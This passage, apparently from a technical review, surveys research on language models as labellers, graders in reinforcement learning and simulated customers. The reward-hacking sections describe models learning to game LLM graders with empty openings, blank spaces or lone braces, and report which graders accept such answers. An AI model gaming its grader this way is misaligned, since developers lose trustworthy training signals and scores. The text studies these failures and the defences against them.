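Hakimi and colleagues could tell whether cheap labels had worked because people had labelled their test set. If the model that supplied the training data also scores the test, the student model learns that model's preferences in training and then scores higher for reproducing them.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with written answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other on two public sets of questions.

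The preference leakage score measures how much two judges favour their own students. Suppose a GPT-trained student beats a Gemini-trained one in 60% of comparisons when GPT judges, but in only 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and its win rate with its own teacher as judge is 20% higher than that. The Gemini-trained student has the same 20% advantage when Gemini judges, so the score, which is the mean of the two advantages, is 20%.

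The bias depended on which two judges were compared. Scores for GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 23.6% with one student model and 27.9% with the other. Llama and Gemini also favoured their own students, but the pair of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7%. A high score doesn't show which judge is right, because each could be rewarding real strengths that its student learned from it. Style explains part of the effect, since the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style.

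The bias was smaller when a different model from the same family judged the answers, and smaller still when the judge was more distantly related. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% when the same models supplied the training data and judged the answers, 8.9% when closely related models judged, and 2.8% when older, more distantly related models did. Training on the large models' choices between pairs of answers, rather than on text they wrote, gave a score of only 5.2%. A developer who uses a commercial model only as a labeller therefore faces less risk of preference leakage than one who trains on its text.

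Telling the judge to be fair did not help. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of human judgements cut one measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used one judge for the training labels and another for the test. A small student model scored 0.771 on a measure of ranking quality, while the larger model that taught it scored 0.577. The paper suggests that the larger model had learned the first judge's particular preferences, which the student was too small to copy. If that is right, a test scored by the first judge could have hidden the student's advantage.

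### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits unrelated to the content of its training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, fine-tuned a student on the rest and asked it about its favourite animal (procedure described in Nief, Fu and colleagues, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026). The student often named the teacher's. The effect appeared reliably when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's API.

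In the original experiments, transfer failed when the teacher and student had different base models (the models they were fine-tuned or prompted from). The proposed explanation is that two copies of one model store their abilities in the same weights, so adjusting the student's weights to reproduce the teacher's numbers also moves its other behaviour towards the teacher's.

Later experiments suggest that transfer is much stronger when teacher and student share a base model, but can occur without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models that differed in starting weights, training data order or both. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any comparison student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When both starting weights and data order differed,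 19% did, typically by less than one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen.

The effect also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training only a small set of added weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). In their test, a student model named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time after the most restricted form of LoRA and 3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. But other ways of limiting changes to the weights also strengthened the effect, as did adding more data, so LoRA is not the only cause.

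Labels can also pass on a trait, though less reliably. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote number sequences, and a judge with a favourite animal only chose between them. The researchers trained one student on these choices and another on the reverse choices. The first student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the second did on 96% of questions when the animal was a lion, 82% when it was a cat and 52%, close to chance, when it was a panda.

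Those choices came from the probabilities the judge assigned to each sequence. The figures fell to 12%, 0% and 34% when the same model, prompted to love the animal, named its preferred sequence as an ordinary labeller would. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a judge's scores could also pass on a preference during reinforcement learning. The shifts were small, appeared in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment and were undetectable when the judge came from another model family.

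A developer who labels data with a commercial model and trains an unrelated open-weight classifier therefore has little reason to worry about subliminal transfer. The risk is greater for someone who fine-tunes a commercial model on its own output, if the provider's terms allow it. Inspecting the data for signs of the trait would not help, because in the original experiments the trait still transferred after everything except the numbers had been removed.

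## A language model as the grader in reinforcement learning

A labeller marks a dataset once, so its mistakes don't change afterwards. A grader in reinforcement learning marks new answers throughout training, and training shifts the model towards answers that get higher marks. Reward hacking begins when the model happens to produce a few worthless answers of a kind the grader passes, and training makes that kind more common.

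### A training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a run that failed in this way. The run trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 30,000 questions with known answers. The grader was Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model from the same family. It received the question, a reference answer and the smaller model's response, and replied yes or no to whether the two answers matched. This should be easy, since the grader doesn't have to solve the question itself.

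During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with the same two-word heading for a thought process, with nothing after it, and the rest with similar openings. The grader marked about 90% of these empty responses as correct.

Zhao and colleagues then tested other graders with ten empty responses. Some were openings like these, and others were only a punctuation mark or a blank space. The table shows the share that each grader accepted, averaged over five sets of questions, and the highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one set. The accuracy column comes from VerifyBench, a public test that uses ordinary answers.

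| Grader (2025 results) | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |

The three commercial models did far better than the two large open-weight ones, but Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space as the solution to 58% of the problems in one mathematics set. Within the Qwen family, the larger models, with 32 and 72 billion weights, accepted more empty responses than those with 7 and 14 billion.

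Newer models can be much harder to fool, but not all are. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) audited graders in November 2026 with 14 worthless responses and 471 mathematics problems. The open-weight Qwen3.8-27B accepted one of the responses on 1.5% of the problems, another on 0.4% and the other twelve on none. But Qwen3.6-35B, also released in 2026, accepted a single opening brace as the answer to 84.7% of the problems.

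### Why an accurate grader can still fail

A grader's accuracy depends on which answers are in the test. Suppose a grader is right about 95% of ordinary answers but accepts 60% of empty ones. If one test answer in 1,000 is empty, its accuracy comes out at 94.9%, and nobody would notice the flaw. If training then pushes the share of empty answers to 94%, as in the collapsed run, accuracy becomes

0.06 × 95% + 0.94 × 40% = 43%

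The grader has not changed, but it is now used on the answers it marks least accurately. On ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human markers (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The grader's accuracy matters up to a point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic grading. In one, graders that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before training, while graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, a grader far more accurate than a standard rule-based check improved the trained model by only 0.8 points more than the check did.

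As with labels, the pattern of the errors often matters more than their number. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic using graders with deliberate flaws. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When a grader accepted every answer containing the word "python", the model began to write pieces of code with invented output. Gupta and Joshi put its final accuracy at 0.6%, against 85.6% with error-free grading. When the grader instead accepted every answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because the model could add the word and still do the sum. Egashira and colleagues warn that a model can collapse even if the grader's false-positive rate is very low when training begins.

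Researchers disagree about how often training makes a grader's errors more frequent. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two views. One is that training tolerates false positives, and any reward hacking comes from habits the model already had. The other is that training amplifies even a trace of hacking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) has evidence for both. Its experiments trained a small model against several flawed checkers while an exact checker separately scored every attempt. Flaws that left the ranking of answers intact did no harm, including those of a language model acting as grader, but the trained model hacked two checkers that were too lenient. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the harm depends mostly on whether the model can find and reproduce an error, which would explain most of the conflicting results.

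### Exposure: which flaw a model finds

Testing a grader for flaws doesn't show which of them a model will exploit, because the model may never produce the answers that trigger them. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine two rates that a developer can measure before training:

exposure = how often the starting model produces a flawed pattern × how often the grader accepts it

Their training runs used 256 answers per step. If 4% of the starting model's answers consist of an empty opening, and the grader accepts that opening 60% of the time, the model collects

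256 × 0.04 × 0.60 ≈ 6

wrongly rewarded answers per step. Now take a pattern that the grader accepts 90% of the time but that makes up only 0.3% of the answers. It collects about 0.7 rewards per step. A test of the grader alone would single out the rare pattern as the greater danger, yet training will reinforce the common one almost nine times as often at the start. From the timing of their own runs, Lyu and colleagues derived a formula for when exploitation sets in. It gives about step 43 for the common pattern and step 410 for the rare one, well after the end of a 300-step run.

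To test the idea, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The model hardly ever wrote worthless answers on its own (19 out of 174,760), so they first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with examples of 14 worthless patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares so that every pattern appeared at all three. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong answers that showed it and still passed had risen, as a share of all answers, by at least five percentage points in two successive checks.

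The main experiment had 36 runs with seven open-weight graders, and the model exploited the grader in 12 of them. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs, and was the one the starting model produced most often in only two.

Six further runs each used two planted patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose pairs for which exposure predicted that the model would exploit one pattern first, while either the false-positive rate or the frequency predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs. In another four runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, and exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit first in three of them. Blocking the pattern that the model had previously exploited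 first delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps, after which the model exploited a different one.

This is good evidence about which of several known flaws a model will exploit first, but weak evidence about how often hacking occurs in ordinary training. Three of the 36 runs had no planted patterns, and no exploitation occurred in them, but the model in Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed without any planting. A larger model might also find patterns that nobody thought to list. All the graders were open-weight models, so the experiment does not show how soon a model would find the flaws of a commercial one.

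### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues split their problems by difficulty. The starting model had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. Among the runs with planted patterns, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 on hard problems and none of the 12 on easy problems.

The likely reason lies in how the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns rewards into changes to the model. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, in this case eight. An accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one 0. The training software then calculates each answer's advantage:

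advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to its size. If the grader accepts a share *q* of the eight answers, the advantage of an accepted answer works out as

√(7(1 − *q*) ÷ (8*q*))

An answer has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight that the grader accepts, but about 0.5 if the grader accepts six. When the grader wrongly accepts an empty answer on a hard problem, that answer is often the only one accepted in its group, so training reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, the grader also accepts several correct answers, so training reinforces the empty one less.

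Rejections widen the gap. A rejected answer has an advantage of about −0.4 in the group with one success and −1.6 in the group with six. An empty answer that the grader accepts 60% of the time therefore averages

- on the hard problem: 0.6 × 2.5 − 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3
- on the easy problem: 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.6 ≈ −0.3

Training encourages the trick on hard problems and discourages it on easy ones, where an honest attempt passes more often than the trick. In the actual runs, the graders with serious flaws initially accepted 19 to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61 to 67% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted trick had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because the two groups of problems came partly from different collections. Developers can hardly avoid training on hard problems, because the model still has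 to learn to solve them.

### Fine-tuning the grader

Fine-tuning can make a grader safer or easier to exploit, depending on the training examples. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a grader with 1.5 billion weights to judge mathematics answers. Among answers that a rule-based check had failed to pass, the share of correct ones it recognised rose from 49% to 62%. When they used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, the reward rose sharply after about 450 rounds, while GPT-4o, which marked samples of the same answers as a check, gave lower and lower scores. The model had learned to produce single symbols and long strings of gibberish, which the grader passed. The grader without fine-tuning was less accurate but showed no sign of being exploited.

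Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same two graders. The fine-tuned grader accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, while the original did so on 13%. On hard problems, models exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs and the original in one.

Zhao and colleagues had more success because they included empty answers in the fine-tuning data. They had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these examples and 160,000 ordinary ones. The new grader accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and was 94.5% accurate on ordinary answers, about the same as GPT-4o.

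Much of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the empty responses without fine-tuning, and 1.1% after other researchers fine-tuned it on the 160,000 ordinary examples. The extra 20,000 examples helped mainly in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. These extra examples are cheap to produce because each needs only one call to a small commercial model and no human label, but the developer also has to pay for fine-tuning on all 180,000 examples.

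Zhao and colleagues did not train a model against their improved grader, so they measured its low error rate only on fixed answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar defence that another team tested during training. The defence cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. A new search still found short strings that the improved graders accepted 9 to 31% of the time.

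Whether the grader reasons before giving its verdict may also matter. Huang and colleagues also trained a model against xVerify, a grader that gives its verdict without reasoning first. xVerify's scores stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout, and none of the models in Lyu and colleagues' runs exploited a smaller version of xVerify.

A developer who uses a commercial grader can fine-tune it only if the provider offers that service, but can always change the prompt. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large graders sometimes solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response they are grading. Leaving the question out of the prompt prevents this. On three mathematics sets, Qwen2.5-72B accepted between 54 and 88% of empty responses when the prompt included the question, and between 0 and 3% when it didn't. On a set of general reasoning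 questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and many answers to such questions are impossible to judge without the question.

Having the grader reason step by step and taking its majority verdict was less reliable. This lowered the overall rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 67% to 51%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 13% to 40%. It also requires the grader to judge each answer five times.

### Limiting what training can change

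Developers can also leave the grader unchanged and restrict the training. The usual method is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's word choices drift from those of the starting model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared this penalty with their own method, gradient regularisation, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method steers training away from weights at which a tiny change would sharply change the reward. They argue that tricks that fool a grader tend to occur at such weights, because a slightly different answer would no longer fool it.

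They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on school arithmetic, with an equally small model as the grader. The trained model's accuracy on test questions was:

| Training method | Language model as grader | Rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No restriction | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Gradient regularisation takes little extra computing. In a similar experiment, writing the answers for one training step took 7.4 seconds, and updating the weights took 0.15 seconds with the method and 0.06 without it. A developer also has to run trials to find the right strength of regularisation. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could steer training towards a wrong answer if the grader accepts many variations of it, though they did not see this happen.

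The KL penalty only works if it is strong enough. Zhao and colleagues' training settings included a weak one, and their model collapsed anyway.

### Auditing the grader before training

An audit like Lyu and colleagues' costs little compared with a failed run. They sampled 4,000 answers from the starting model for each level of difficulty, about 5% of what a full run produces. They also had the grader mark 14 patterns on each of 471 problems, which took 6,594 verdicts, compared with 76,800 for a run of 300 steps. Lambert estimates that a commercial model costs less than a cent per verdict. At that price, the audit would cost under $66 and grading the full run under $768.

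The audit finds only patterns already on the list, and the developer still has to fix whatever it finds. It also predicts only the first exploit. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the model went on to exploit a different pattern that the grader accepted even more readily. A developer would therefore have to repeat the audit during training, and again whenever a provider changes a commercial grader.

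### Rule-based checks

When a program can compare the final answer with a reference, empty answers hardly ever pass. Huang and colleagues tested three common rule-based checkers for mathematics, and more than 99% of the answers they passed were correct. Running such a checker costs almost nothing. However, the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, mostly because of an unexpected format, and did worse on answers from stronger models. Wrong rejections slow learning and can lower the final result, but they don't reward the model for writing nonsense.

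A common compromise is to run the rule-based check first and send only the answers it rejects to a language model. With the grader that Huang and colleagues had not fine-tuned, this raised the trained model's average score on mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3 and lengthened training by 25.7%. The compromise recovers correct answers that the rule-based check wrongly rejects, but it doesn't block empty answers, because the check also rejects those and sends them to the language model, which may accept them. The fine-tuned grader that failed after 450 rounds was used in this way.

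No simple rule can grade a customer-service conversation, whether the customer is real or simulated, or judge how well a simulated user plays its role. Developers most need a language model as the grader for tasks like these, which are also the least studied. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, most used mathematics problems, and none trained an agent.

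## A customer-service test repeated with 451 people in place of simulated users

A simple program can check part of a customer-service conversation, such as whether the agent cancelled the right order. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test based on that idea, in which a language model plays the customer. In 2026, two teams ran its tasks with people as the customers instead, and the agent's success rate depended on who played the customer.

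### How τ-bench works

The agent works for an invented shop or airline. It has a database of customers and their orders or bookings, tools for searching and changing it, and a written policy. The shop's policy, for example, allows exchanges only after delivery. The test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

Each task comes with instructions that the agent never receives. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The model playing Mei works from these instructions and, as in *CXBench*, does not receive the agent's database searches.

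When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. In Mei's case, the only change should be the return of the bottle, refunded to her credit card. The agent's messages must also contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The reward is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

A reward of 1 doesn't guarantee good service. As Yao and colleagues point out, the agent might return the bottle without asking Mei to confirm, which breaks the policy. The rule also works only if the instructions lead to a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran an agent on the tasks many times to find ambiguous wording. In one sample of 40 failures, they still traced 4 to typos or ambiguities, which they then fixed.

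### The same tasks with people

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three people attempted each task, for a total of 495 conversations, and rated the agent afterwards. Then 31 language models played the same customers. Eighteen were commercial, nine were open-weight, and four had been fine-tuned by other teams to behave like users or like people in general. The agent was GPT-5.2 in every conversation.

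The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models as simulated users, reaching up to 77.8%, and lower with the four fine-tuned models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the fine-tuned models' trouble following complicated instructions.

### The User-Sim Index

To measure how closely each model resembled the people, Zhou and colleagues averaged six scores into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four scores cover behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives and when, how the user asks questions and expresses doubt, and how the user reacts to errors. The fifth is based on the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users, averaged across five levels of task difficulty. The sixth compares the model's ratings of the agent with people's ratings.

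The behaviour scores come from simple counts, such as the share of messages containing "please", "thanks" or "sorry". For each count,

match = 100 × 2 × the smaller value ÷ (simulator's value + people's value)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so its match score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3) ≈ 48. Equal rates score 100, and a rate double or half the human one scores 67. Because the formula compares averages, a simulator that is always moderately polite can match a population in which half the people are very polite and half are curt.

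| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Success rates | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
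| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

People score below 100 because the three groups of participants also differed from one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, is an open-weight model, but it scored only slightly higher than the best commercial model. All five models in the table scored lowest on style.

### Four differences in behaviour

People kept 29.0% of their messages to three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one person returning an air purifier typed only those. GPT-4o began with "Sure!" and answered in full sentences.

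Simulated users tend to give more details at once than people do. GPT-4o finished the air purifier task in three turns, while the person took eight and gave details only when the agent asked. UserLM-8B, one of the fine-tuned models, averaged 4.8 identifiers per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, while people averaged 2.6.

As a simulated user, GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate. While trying to exchange a luggage set, for example, it wrote that it was crossing its fingers and might be cursed. UserLM-8B instead expressed certainty too often, in 10.6% of its messages compared with 1.0% for people.

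**Reaction to errors.** When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, one person bluntly replied that it was the wrong reservation, then said so again. In the same task, GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised for not knowing which booking was right and told the agent to add three bags to a different one. GPT-4o suggested a different approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. The program counted such phrases in all messages, not only those that followed a mistake, so these rates are a rough guide to how users react to errors.

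An agent that meets only customers like these rarely has to draw out a missing detail or deal with annoyance. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and use it to explain the higher success rates. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing one behaviour at a time.

### Inflated ratings

GPT-5.1 also gave the agent better ratings than people did for the same conversations. Its average was 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A developer who replaced a customer survey with GPT-5.1 would therefore get the success rate roughly right but greatly overestimate how much customers liked the agent.

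The automatic reward was a poor guide to people's opinions too. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that earned a reward of 0, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that earned a 1. The participants may have been wrong in some of these cases, because they had no list of the correct database changes and could easily have missed a refund to the wrong card. In others, the program may have rejected a reasonable solution.

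### More capable models are not always more realistic

Zhou and colleagues compared the index with each model's position on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes for the better of two answers. More capable models were reliably more realistic as simulated users only in the GPT series, where the score rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Among Google's models, the score fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8.

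A likely reason, according to *MIMESIS*, is that companies train assistants to be helpful and explicit, while real users can be vague, impatient or uncooperative. The paper also tested newer models on a version of the index that leaves out the ratings. GPT-5.5 scored 76.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 69.3, while people scored 91.8. Two small models trained to play users scored about 80.

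Asking a model to behave more like a person can have the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

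### What this does to a claimed success rate

A company that tested its agent with the most favourable of the 31 simulators would report a success rate of 77.8% and expect 222 failures per 1,000 customers. If real customers behaved like the participants, it would get 364, or 64% more. Chance can't explain this 14-point gap, since the margin of error on 495 conversations is about 4 points.

*MIMESIS* reports a wider gap with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's success rate was 63.6% with real users, but between 82.4% and 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. It therefore failed more than twice as often with real users as with these simulators. Two small Qwen3.5 models that had not been trained to act as users gave too low a success rate, about 48%. With simulators trained for the task, the rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with real users.

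This gap is probably overstated. The 63.6% and the human scores on the behaviour measures are identical to those Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2, which suggests that both papers used the same conversations with people. If so, part of the gap exists because GPT-5.5 is a better agent than GPT-5.2, and a simulator that lowers GPT-5.5's score to 63.6% is harder to serve than people are.

The choice of simulator can itself change an agent's success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also names the simulator.

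### When a ranking of agents survives

A simulator that raises every agent's score by the same number of points leaves their ranking unchanged. The ranking can also stay the same when the simulator removes the same proportion of each agent's failures. Suppose two agents succeed with 64% and 70% of real customers, and the simulator removes 55% of each agent's failures. Their scores become 83.8% and 86.5%. The better agent still ranks first, but the gap has shrunk from 6 points to 2.7, so the developer needs nearly three times as many conversations to detect it.

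The order reverses when the weaker agent gains more from the simulator than the stronger one, and the difference exceeds the stronger agent's true lead:

| Agent | Success with people | Gain from the simulator | Success with the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks good questions | 64% | 14 points | 78% |
| Rarely asks questions | 58% | 22 points | 80% |

In this made-up case, the second agent looks better because simulated customers volunteer information it should have asked for. A ranking from simulated customers is more reliable when the agents differ in something the customer hardly affects, such as calculating refunds correctly, than when they differ in how they handle vague or irritated people.

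Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Seshadri and colleagues had people test more than one agent, so their results don't show how often rankings on τ-bench would reverse if people replaced the simulated users. The Nubank comparison suggests that rankings can reverse, since a prompted GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the best of four agents last.

Zhou and colleagues recommend first using simulators to compare agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order. This check would detect only large reversals. With 165 conversations per agent, the margin of error on the difference between two agents is about 10 points, which is too large to confirm the 6-point lead in the table.

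### Differences between groups of speakers

A simulator that is accurate on average can still be wrong about particular groups. Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks, again with GPT-4o as the agent. In the United States, they compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which has its own grammar and vocabulary.

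| Age | Success, Standard American English | Success, AAVE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 points |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 points |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 points |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 points |

With GPT-4o as the simulated user, the success rate on these tasks was 50.0%, almost the same as with speakers of Standard American English and more than 10 points higher than with AAVE speakers. The match with Standard American English speakers is partly luck, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of tasks from six levels of simulated difficulty, which fixed the simulated average at 50%.

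The gap between the two groups remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. With AAVE speakers, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong, such as the item, in 39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2% for the other group. The two groups differed in race as well as dialect, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the way people wrote. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 participants, so its exact figure is uncertain.

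Among participants aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. Giving the simulated user a local name and city brought its results closer to those of Indian participants but further from those of Kenyan participants.

Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulators understate success on the hardest tasks. The American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where GPT-4o's simulated customers had failed all five attempts. Some of this difference comes from choosing the tasks by those failures. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so a second round of simulations would probably have produced some successes. Each level of difficulty also had only three tasks.

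### How far to trust the human results

The participants in both studies were also playing a role, since they were paid to pursue a goal from a sheet of instructions that they could misread or partly forget. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user was at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. If the 62.2% also applied to Zhou and colleagues' participants, users would account for about 23 of the 36 percentage points of failure. Real customers can forget things too, but they don't misread a description of what they want. The success rate with real customers might therefore be higher than 63.6%, in which case the simulators overstate it by less than they appear to.

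Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5, itself a commercial model, to screen for careless participants in their test of commercial simulators. They kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the person had played the role properly and answered the survey thoughtfully. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had found acceptable. If it tended to reject people who wrote oddly or very little, the remaining participants would look more like simulated users than people really do.

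Later audits also found faults in the tasks and rewards of this version of τ-bench. These faults affect the exact success rates but matter less for the comparison between people and simulators, because both faced the same tasks and scoring rule. The faults could still distort the comparison if a faulty task confused people more than models. All of the evidence comes from English text conversations about shopping and flights.

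Some simulators came close to people on a single measure. GPT-5.1 scored 88.1 for its reactions to errors, against 93.5 for people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human score on success rates, though its behaviour was among the least realistic. With 31 models tested, one match may be chance, and it held for only one agent. But it suggests that unrealistic behaviour does not always inflate the success rate, perhaps because some habits make the agent's job easier and others make it harder. A developer who wanted only to forecast the success rate could consider such a simulator, but an assistant trained with it would get little practice with the short, blunt messages that people send.

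## Whether simulated users follow their instructions, and what each conversation costs

In τ-bench, the model playing a customer has private instructions and general rules, such as not inventing facts and waiting for the agent to ask before giving details. Following all of these is different from resembling real customers. Many real customers open with their name and phone number, but a simulated customer who does so breaks the rules. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured only whether simulated users followed their instructions and rules, not whether they resembled real people.

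Seven models played the customer in 375 tasks across retail, airlines, banking and telecoms, with GPT-5.5 as the agent every time. The telecom tasks come from *τ²-Bench*, a 2025 extension of τ-bench in which both the agent and the customer have tools. The agent has to talk the customer through repairing a simulated phone, and succeeds if the phone works at the end.

### The fidelity score

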